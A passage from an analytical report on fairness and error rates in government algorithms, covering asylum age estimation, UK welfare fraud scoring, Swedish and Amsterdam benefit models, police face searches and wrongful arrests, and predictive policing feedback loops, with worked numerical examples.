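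These disparities don't mean the Home Office chose an unusually bad product. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* places Cognitec's newer algorithm among the top five on one of NIST's main tests and reports that disparities are shrinking in the latest systems. Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that every algorithm in the NIST programme shows demographic bias, and that its own algorithm's bias is low for a system of its accuracy.

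The software misclassified two thirds of 16-year-olds, but this false positive rate isn't comparable to the officers' 17% error rate, which is the share of their positive judgments that were wrong (the complement of precision). To compare the software with the officers fairly, the Home Office would need to run it on people whom officers had also judged and whose real ages later became known.

### The challenge age

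The simplest way to protect children from these errors is to use a *challenge age*, a threshold set above the legal one. Shops that sell alcohol often ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age is 18. In asylum cases, a challenge age gives people the benefit of the doubt. If it were set at 24, the system would count people as adults only if it estimated them to be 24 or over.

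Lighthouse Reports calculated that raising the challenge age from 18 to 24 with Cognitec's algorithm reduces the number of children classed as adults. But a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be misclassified when the challenge age is 18, and more than ten times as likely when it is 24.

Both can be true because the errors become rare much faster in one group than in the other. Suppose the estimates for Eastern European 16-year-olds follow a bell curve centred on 16, and those for West African 16-year-olds follow one centred on 18. Both curves have a standard deviation of 2.5 years. These figures are invented, but they roughly reproduce the pattern in the NIST data. Out of 10,000 children in each group, the system would class the following numbers as adults:

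| Challenge age | West African | Eastern European | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5,000 | 2,119 | 2,881 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2,119 | 548 | 1,571 | 3.9 |
| 22 | 548 | 82 | 466 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 82 | 7 | 75 | 12 |

At a cutoff of 24, the system makes a mistake if its estimate is eight years above the typical estimate for an Eastern European child, but only six years above the typical estimate for a West African child. At any given cutoff, West African children therefore have the same error rate that Eastern European children have at a cutoff two years lower. On a bell curve, each rise in the cutoff removes a larger proportion of the remaining errors the further the cutoff is from the typical estimate, so raising it removes a larger proportion of the Eastern European errors than of the West African errors.

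The higher cutoff is clearly better for a West African child, whose risk in this example falls from 50% to 0.8%, so the rising ratio is a poor argument for keeping the cutoff at 18. The ratio does show that the remaining errors fall increasingly on West African children, who account for 70% of the mistakes at 18 and 92% at 24. The overall error rate would not show this.

Ratios also become unreliable when errors are rare. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier Cognitec algorithm on office photographs with a challenge age of 25. The algorithm misclassified about 4% of West African boys aged 17 and none of the Eastern European boys, so the ratio between the two rates is undefined. For East Africans aged 17, the rate was 0.6% among boys and 8% among girls, a gap that comparing only regions would miss.

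A high cutoff makes the system count many adults as children. With the same algorithm and a challenge age of 25, Hanaoka and colleagues found that 2.7% of 17-year-olds and 12.5% of 20-year-olds received an estimate of 25 or over, averaged across both sexes and six regions, so the other 87.5% of 20-year-olds would count as children. Raising the challenge age to 28 cut the error among 17-year-olds to 0.6%, but the system then recognized only 3.2% of 20-year-olds as adults. A cutoff high enough to protect nearly all children is therefore little help with people in their late teens and early twenties, who are the hardest for officers to judge. The Home Office's guide mentions 25 as a common choice for online age checks but gives no figure for asylum cases.

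### How an estimate could change a decision

The Home Office's best answer to its critics is the rule that officers must treat doubtful cases as children. The department told Lighthouse Reports that this would always happen "in cases of uncertainty" until someone made a further assessment. But a software estimate can remove the uncertainty that triggers the rule. Suppose two officers are unsure about the age of a girl from Eritrea and would therefore treat her as a child. If the software puts her age at 23, they may feel confident that she is significantly over 18.

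The Home Office could avoid this by letting the estimate work in one direction only. Officers would first reach their own decision. A low estimate could then overturn a decision that someone is an adult, but a high estimate could never support that decision. The software then could not cause any child to be classed as an adult, provided that officers didn't become less careful because they expected it to catch their mistakes. It would also do less to identify adults who pose as children. Ministers want it to identify them too, and when the department announced the plan, it promised to "root out illegal migrants gaming the system".

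When Jha wrote in early November, testing was due to continue through 2026. In late October, the campaign group Foxglove was still pressing the Home Secretary, in *Email Shabana Mahmood*, to publish the official impact assessments. The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory to review the test and trial reports independently. The most useful result would be the error rate for children photographed on arrival, broken down by region and sex, with and without the officers' judgement.

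### ETIAS and small groups of travellers

ETIAS, the planned EU travel permit, would screen far more people than either of these systems, but it still has no start date. Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* on 14 October that the application portal was not open, and linked the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. Three days later, Rowland (2026) wrote in *ETIAS* that a launch in 2026 was unlikely. According to Politis' *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date*, applicants will give personal details and answer security questions, and most should get a response within minutes.

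Visitors from rarely seen groups could still have trouble. The ETIAS regulation bases its risk indicators partly on statistics about groups of travellers with abnormal rates of overstaying, and in a small group a rate can look abnormal by chance. Suppose 2% of all visitors overstay. Among 100 groups of 20 visitors with the same underlying rate, about six would include at least two overstayers, giving those groups recorded rates of at least 10%, five times the average. A group of 20,000 would practically never have a recorded rate that high by chance. If officials then refused permits to people from those small groups, the register would never contain the later visits that could reveal the mistake.

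## Fraud detection in welfare benefits

Benefit agencies use statistical models to choose which claims to check for fraud. One well-documented British model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants must wait for their first payment, and an advance lets them borrow up to that amount to cover their bills. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

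The scheme attracted fraud after applications moved online. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that auditors suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP introduced its model in response. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests. It uses the details of a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the risk is high, a caseworker reviews the request and decides whether to pay. DWP left the model's design and the size and make-up of its training data out of the record, saying that publishing them could help fraudsters.

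### Who gets flagged

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged different groups, and how often a caseworker upheld the flag by refusing the advance. A value of 1 means that a group had the same rate as its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of flags | Rate at which flags were upheld |
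|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, and their flags were less than a quarter as likely to be upheld. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit, but those in the data qualified through a partner or because the government was moving them from tax credits, an older benefit. They made up 0.1% of the data, and DWP advises caution because the sample is so small.

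That warning applies more to the 0.23 than to the flag rate. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, says the model scored about a million people in a year, which would put roughly 1,000 in the oldest group. If it flagged 200 of those and caseworkers upheld ten, a few different decisions would noticeably change the 0.23. But a flag rate 49 times the normal one among 1,000 people is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both differences were statistically significant, and the much larger group aged 55 to 65 shows the same pattern less strongly.

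This is what one would expect from a model trained on few honest requests from older people, but it isn't proof. DWP doesn't publish the model's inputs, so the scores might rise because of age itself or because of something that tends to come with age in this data, such as a recent move from tax credits.

### Equal precision with more innocent people flagged

The figures for non-UK nationals look less alarming. The model flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but caseworkers upheld about the same share of flags in both groups. If a refusal means fraud, precision was about equal, and a defender of the model could say that a flag is equally good evidence against a person from either group.

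Innocent non-UK nationals are still much more likely to be flagged. DWP doesn't publish the underlying rates, so suppose the model flags 1% of requests in each comparison group and caseworkers uphold 20% of those flags. Applying the published ratios to 10,000 requests from each group gives:

| | Comparison group | Non-UK nationals | Couples | Aged 66 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 227 | 83 | 4,924 |
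| Refused by a caseworker | 20 | 44 | 4 | 227 |
| Approved by a caseworker | 80 | 183 | 79 | 4,697 |

Caseworkers clear 183 non-UK nationals flagged by the model for every 80 flagged UK nationals they clear. The ratio is about 2.3, and would be at least 2.27 whatever rates we assumed for UK nationals. Equal precision means the same proportion of flags is wrong in each group, so a group with more than twice as many flags also has more than twice as many wrong ones.

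Rearranging the formula for precision shows when this is unavoidable. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of frauds the model catches and *p* its precision, the false positive rate is

*f* = *t* × (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*).

If *t* and *p* are the same for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so fraudulent requests can resemble honest ones from a particular group. If criminals often pose as newly arrived foreigners, real newcomers will face more checks even though they are no more likely to cheat.

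DWP judges fairness by whether the two ratios are "consistent", which broadly means that they move in the same direction. This is a poor test. A well-calibrated model with a single threshold could easily flag one group more often while being equally precise for both, as happened with nationality. DWP counts that as an inconsistency. It counts the result for couples as good because both ratios are below 1, even though a flag on a couple was only 0.24 times as likely to be upheld as a flag on a single person. That is almost as low as the ratio for the oldest claimants. In the example above, the model sends about as many honest couples as honest single people to a caseworker, but finds only a fifth as many requests to refuse among couples.

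Removing nationality from the model would not have prevented the disparity. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into complaints about the model. It reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP showed it confidential information and assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor. Other details of a claim must therefore differ between UK and non-UK nationals in ways that affect the score. The IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage and took no further action. That may be right if the extra flags fall mainly on people from outside Europe, but the published figures don't separate EU citizens from other non-UK nationals.

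Age was also the only characteristic protected by discrimination law that DWP could measure in the assessment, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about themselves. Trendall quotes a complaint by Amnesty International that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An internal analysis from February 2024 had examined more characteristics, including disability and marital status, and found significant disparities for all of them, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

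### Why a refusal is not proof of fraud

DWP counts a flag as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance, even if no confession, court ruling or later investigation confirms fraud. A caseworker might refuse an honest claimant who can't produce the right document in time, or pay a fraudster who has convincing papers.

These mistakes could make a model look equally precise for two groups when it is not. Suppose it flags 100 UK nationals and 100 non-UK nationals. Among the UK nationals, caseworkers refuse 19 fraudsters and one honest person. Among the non-UK nationals, they refuse 12 fraudsters and seven honest people whose documents are abroad. The refusal rates are 20% and 19%, a ratio similar to the one DWP found, but the true precision is 19% for UK nationals and 12% for non-UK nationals.

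The model also learns from past decisions on advances, so mistaken refusals could add to the problem of selective labels. Refusing an advance doesn't decide the main Universal Credit claim, so DWP could get some idea of how often caseworkers refuse honest people by tracking what happens to those claims. If most of the people refused an advance later prove their identity and receive the benefit, many of the refusals were probably mistakes.

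### The safeguards and what they can catch

DWP doesn't tell caseworkers a request's risk score, or even that the model referred it. It also sends them a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk. Caseworkers therefore can't assume that a request is suspicious just because they received it, which should reduce the model's influence on the decision. Claimants can appeal against a refusal or ask for another advance.

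Having caseworkers review some low-risk requests also lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses and collect examples that the model didn't flag. This helps much less with rare groups, because a random sample of 5,000 requests would include about five people aged 66 or over. To learn what honest requests from them look like, DWP would have to sample them far more heavily than everyone else.

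For most people whom a caseworker clears, a flag causes only a short delay. The median delay is one day, while requests that no fraud control picks out are typically paid on the same day. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. It also covers only approved requests, so it leaves out honest people who were refused and who may go without money until their first regular payment.

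DWP's main defence is that the alternatives are worse. It could pay everyone without checks and lose money to organized fraud, or it could make every claimant prove their circumstances first. Before it had the model and its other automated controls, it required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. Even non-UK nationals are probably better off on average than they were under that rule. If the model flags 2% or 3% of them and most of those flagged wait an extra day, the total burden is far smaller than if they all had to attend an appointment. The argument is weaker for the oldest claimants, because the model may flag a large share of them and is rarely right when it does.

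### What the model saves

DWP says the model is about three times as effective as random selection, because caseworkers refuse the requests it flags at 2.9 times the rate of those in a random sample. The model may still miss most of the fraud. The share of refusable requests it catches is 2.9 times the share of all requests it flags, so if it flags 2% of requests, it catches about 6% of those that caseworkers would refuse if they reviewed everything.

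DWP withholds the number of flags, but the fairness figures limit how large a share of people the model can flag. People aged 66 and over are flagged 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. Since the model can't flag more than 100% of the older group, it flags at most about 2% of the younger one. The same calculation with the other ratios gives a limit below 6% for every age group under 66, so the model must miss most of the requests a caseworker would refuse.

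The savings are correspondingly small. Schofield, the department's most senior official, wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). Caseworkers had refused about 7,000 of the requests it flagged. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* puts the savings at £4.4 million. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, and DWP did not say.

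Fraud in advances has fallen much more than that, to an estimated £0–60 million in 2024–25. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole, and the model may have helped indirectly by deterring fraudsters. But DWP doesn't run random checks to measure fraud in advances. It infers the amount from wider statistics, and a range that starts at zero can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

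DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model because it was not working as well as expected for some groups. DWP followed up on its effectiveness in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September. For retraining to have helped older claimants, the model would need to flag fewer of them and caseworkers would need to uphold a larger share of the remaining flags.

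A second model could affect many more people. DWP is testing AI to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews involve much larger sums than advances do. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, puts the savings at £581 million from 1.15 million reviews by March 2025. Choosing cases better could save a lot of money, but bias in this model could also do more harm than bias in the one for advances.

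Results by group may be hard to obtain. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the outcomes were by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. The word "directly" matters because the advances model refers requests to a caseworker who decides on payment, which DWP evidently doesn't count as a fraud investigation.

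### Sweden's error rates among people who made no mistake

The most useful figure missing from the British assessment is each group's false positive rate. To calculate it, DWP would have to find out how many of the people the model did not flag in each group were honest.

In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an investigation of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. The agency pays a benefit to parents who stay home with a sick child, and it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. The journalists obtained data on about 6,000 applications that the agency had selected for checks in 2017, including the results of those checks. Among applicants who had made no mistake, the model was more likely to flag women than men. It was also more likely to flag people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university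 degree.

Not all of these groups are out of distribution. Women make up a large share of the parents who claim this benefit, so a shortage of data can't easily explain the higher error rate for women. The agency defended the system as lawful and would not disclose how it worked, saying that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

A flag could also have worse consequences in Sweden than in Britain. The Swedish agency passed the highest-scoring cases to fraud investigators, who suspected deliberate wrongdoing before they looked at the evidence and could seek information from banks, schools or neighbours. An honest parent who had been flagged had to overcome that suspicion. In Britain, a caseworker who receives a request for an advance doesn't know whether the model flagged it.

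### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters from the mid-2000s until 2019. It often demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit because of a small error, which left many families deep in debt. One of its risk models used non-Dutch nationality as an indicator. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

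Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better, so it developed Smart Check, a model that would score applications for social assistance and send the riskiest to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project's history in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender, age and postal code. It added up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a score. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

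The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In testing, it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. In response, the developers gave less weight in the training data to past applicants with a non-Western background whom investigators had found to be at fault, and more weight to equivalent Western applicants.

Suppose the data contains 400 non-Western applicants, of whom 240 (60%) were at fault, and 600 Western applicants, of whom 240 (40%) were. The overall rate is 48%. A standard version of this method gives each non-Western applicant at fault a weight of 0.48/0.60, or 0.8, and each Western one a weight of 0.48/0.40, or 1.2. By the same calculation, non-Western applicants who were not at fault get a weight of 1.3 and Western ones about 0.87. Both groups now have a weighted rate of 48%, so the model gains less from characteristics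 that merely indicate a person's background.

In the city's tests, reweighting largely removed the bias. Amsterdam then ran the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias moved to other groups. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities, and women more often than men. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, although the city had hoped to investigate fewer people, and it was no better at choosing whom to investigate.

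The shift has several possible causes. The weights balanced a set of people already chosen for investigation, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants, who may differ from them in many ways. Balancing one trait also does nothing to balance another. In the example above, the weights would be the same whatever the proportion of women in each group. Some of the shift may also be chance, since 1,600 applications yield only a modest number of wrong flags for each nationality group or sex.

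The city could have adjusted the weights again and run another pilot, but there was no guarantee that the next applicants would resemble the last. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the deputy mayor responsible for welfare, ended the project, and caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate.

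## Policing: face searches and crime prediction

Police forces use face searches to identify unknown suspects, and some use software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. A false match can do more harm here than in a benefit office, because it may lead directly to an arrest.

### How a face search works

A search usually starts with a still from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software finds the face and converts it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes its features. It then scores how similar this template is to each one in the database, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The police receive the highest-scoring faces, or only those that score above a threshold.

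Suppose each template had two numbers instead of the typical hundreds. A common similarity score multiplies the first numbers of two templates, multiplies their second numbers, and adds the results. If the template from the still is (0.60, 0.80) and the one from an old custody photograph of the culprit is (0.47, 0.88), they score 0.99. An innocent man's photograph at (0.80, 0.60) scores 0.96, so the culprit ranks first. But if the police have never photographed the culprit, the innocent man ranks first, although his score hasn't changed. The search would leave him out if the threshold were 0.98, but return him as the best match if it were 0.95.

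The software learns from example photographs how to keep different people's templates apart. If few of those photographs show people from a particular group, it may place that group's templates too close together, so that two strangers score as high as two photographs of one person. The error then harms someone in the database who resembles the culprit and usually belongs to the same group.

### The test of the UK's national search tool

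The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software. Cognitec, which the Home Office later chose for age estimation, makes the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how well version 5.5 matched photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.

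When a volunteer's photograph was in the database and there was no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs were not in the database, so that every candidate was wrong. The last four columns show how often those searches returned somebody:

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
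|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, repeats a claim that the software is 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Asian faces than for white ones. That ratio could easily have been 50 or 200, because the 0.04% false match rate for white faces at 0.80 probably comes from a single wrong result in roughly 1,600 searches. The gap is still much too large to be chance.

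At the same threshold, the software returned wrong candidates for 9.9% of Black women but 0.4% of Black men, so unfamiliarity with some ethnic groups doesn't fully explain the results either. The test measured these errors but not their cause.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match, which protects innocent people in the database, but the software then missed more of the people it should have found. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83%, so the higher threshold makes a guilty Black man harder to find than a guilty Asian man.

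Real searches are harder than the test because the national database is about 100 times the size of the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, the overall false positive rate in the test was 0.2%. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of a false match, that rate would rise to nearly 20% in the national database. The racial gap might be narrower in practice, though. The test database had equal numbers of white, Asian and Black men and women, whereas in the arrest figures that the laboratory used, white men account for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. A white man therefore has far more potential lookalikes in the real database than in the test.

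### Why police forces had the higher threshold reversed

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

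Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that had produced candidates no longer did. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the right matches. If the council made a similar change, and all 560 of the original lists had included the culprit, the higher threshold should have removed the culprit from only about 40. Either most of the 420 lost lists contained only innocent people, or police photographs are so much worse than the laboratory's that genuine matches often score below 0.90. Forces could find out which by checking how many of the lost lists had led to a confirmed identification.

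Scottish figures suggest that useful results are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. If 56% of those searches had returned candidates, they would have produced about 28 candidate lists for each positive match. This estimate is rough because the Scottish total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images.

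Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about the dispute. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard only in late November 2025 and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the meantime, the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a usable image, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the police, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

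The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. According to the Home Office's summary, however, a search at the operational setting has an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. In the laboratory's results, a rate that high means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

### The replacement

Version 5.5 was already out of date when the laboratory tested it. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia.

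The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers. Within a certain range of thresholds, Idemia's algorithm found the right person in every search and never returned a wrong one. The laboratory also tried a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches. At that threshold, race and sex made no statistically significant difference to the false match rate, although it was higher for people in their twenties (8.2%) than for people over 41 (2.8%). Lowering the threshold to get more leads would therefore probably disadvantage minorities less than it does with the old software.

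These results come from clear photographs of cooperative people. Genuine matches tend to score lower when the search uses a blurred still, and there may then be no threshold that separates correct candidates from incorrect ones.

In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether forces outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm, and whether they would have to keep the new one at its unbiased settings. On 4 November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could start rolling out the new algorithm in 2027. That is more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem.

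### From a match to an arrest

The Home Office's main safeguard is to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and the police look for other evidence before they act.

These checks failed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how two officers arrested him in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, after a face search picked out his 2021 custody photograph. He says the police took the photograph after somebody attacked him on a night out and officers mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge that time but kept the photograph.

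Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, says its officers compared the images themselves before the arrest. Choudhury says that when he later asked his interviewers whether he looked like the man in the picture, they laughed at how little he did. The search for other evidence seems to have failed too. Choudhury was at work during the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes, so a call to his employer might have cleared him. The officers who arrested him came from a different force and wouldn't listen to his explanation. He spent ten hours in a cell waiting for someone to hear it, and the police released him at about two in the morning.

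In the United States, the same mistakes kept Angela Lipps in custody for more than five months. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, ran a face search on footage of a woman stealing from banks, and the software matched it to Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. A detective compared the footage with her driving licence and social media photographs and thought she looked like the thief. When marshals arrested her in July 2025, nobody had interviewed her or established where she was at the time of the thefts. She spent over three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, and police first interviewed her in December. She was freed on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee when the thefts took place. The detective could have sought those records before asking for a warrant.

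Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the face match was their key evidence against that alibi. The authorities later cleared Dillon, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police department. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) sees a pattern in the city's cases, with officers treating face-search candidates as probable cause for an arrest rather than only as leads for an independent investigation.

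A candidate list is weak evidence because if it contains 200 different people, at least 199 of them are not the person in the picture. South Wales Police arrested a Black man who ranked 32nd on a list of possible matches for a stalker, and Wilding reports that the force apologized and paid him damages in November 2025. Staffordshire Police has also searched with composite images, a modern form of the police sketch. One of the academics who developed the composite system told Wilding that its recognition rates are "very poor".

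### What the police gain from live cameras

The police have much better figures for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct (a precision of 99.5%), and 962 arrests followed. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned more than three million faces. A watchlist is far smaller than the national database, which helps.

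Ten false alerts are too few to show whether the cameras treat all groups equally. The surveillance researcher Pete Fussey made a similar objection when the Metropolitan Police cited a 2023 laboratory test as proof that its system was unbiased. Officers meet the person immediately after an alert, so they can usually clear up a mistake in minutes. But Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the cameras misidentified in London, says officers held him for half an hour while he proved who he was.

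Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the police reported a 10.5% drop in crime in the area compared with the year before. The Home Office credits the cameras, but the fall could have other causes. Wilding analyzed earlier figures and found that crime had risen in three of the six neighbouring wards, so some crime may have moved there. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but it produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

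Live searches also seem to have better oversight. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that five audited police forces complied better with data protection rules when using live cameras than when searching stored photographs.

### Predicting where crime will happen

Choudhury's photograph was in the database because the police had wrongly suspected him once before. Software that predicts crime from police records can make the same mistake with whole neighbourhoods.

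Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past patrols favoured A, so the police have 60 recorded offences there and 40 in B. Each month the force sends out ten patrols, and each patrol records five offences wherever it goes. The force could divide the patrols in proportion to past records, or send them all to the district with more. The running totals for A and B would be:

| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the higher district |
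|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| After 1 month | 90 and 60 | 110 and 40 |
| After 2 months | 120 and 80 | 160 and 40 |
| After 5 months | 210 and 140 | 310 and 40 |

Under the first policy, A's share of recorded crime stays at 60% indefinitely, and the new data never corrects the original error. Under the second, the share rises to 89%, which makes the software appear to have been right about A.

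In 2016, Lum and Isaac demonstrated the problem by running a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was about equally common in both groups. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues proved that nearly all patrols can eventually end up in one area, even when they are allocated in proportion to recorded crime. If area A has slightly more crime than area B, each patrol in A finds slightly more, which adds to A's records and brings more patrols there.

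They propose giving an offence less weight the more likely the police were to be there to find it. In the example, dividing each month's new records by the number of patrols gives five offences per patrol in both districts, so the false difference disappears. Records of crimes that the public reports, such as burglaries, depend less on where the police patrol, so the loop is weaker for these crimes.

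Supporters of place-based prediction can point to a field experiment in Los Angeles. Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that their software predicted up to about twice as much crime as police analysts did, and that patrols using it reduced crime by 7.4% on average. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that sold such software. The result doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because a patrol can deter burglars even on a street that the police already watch too closely.

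### Predicting who will offend

From 2013, Chicago's police kept a list of residents whom a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation compared the 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects. If so, the list helped produce arrests that would make its predictions look accurate.

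Interest in such tools has continued, although the EU now bans some of them. Statewatch revealed in 2025 that the UK's Ministry of Justice was working on a model to predict who would commit murder. The ministry described the work as research. Wilding discovered in December 2025 that British police also have a tool that uses number-plate camera records to pick out drivers who make "suspicious" journeys. The tool could help catch drug couriers, who may drive long distances at odd hours and stop only briefly, but an agency nurse who covers night shifts in several towns may make similar journeys.

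The two kinds of tool could give opposite results for the same unfamiliar person. A refugee who has just started working as a delivery driver has no criminal record in the country, so a model trained on arrests might give her a very low score, while the journey tool might flag her in her first week.

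## Detecting that a person is unfamiliar

A threat score doesn't show how much the system knows about people like the one it is scoring. A separate *unfamiliarity score* can measure how far a person's record is from the data the system learned from, whether the difference makes the person look guilty or innocent. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. They developed many of the methods for photographs, and some of these fail badly on records about people.

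### Four measures of unfamiliarity

The resettled refugee with the 99.6% fraud score is a good test case. She had five address changes and eight missing records, while no past claimant had more than three address changes or two missing records. The same formula gives a local man with three address changes and one missing record a 55% probability of fraud, and the agency has often seen claims like his.

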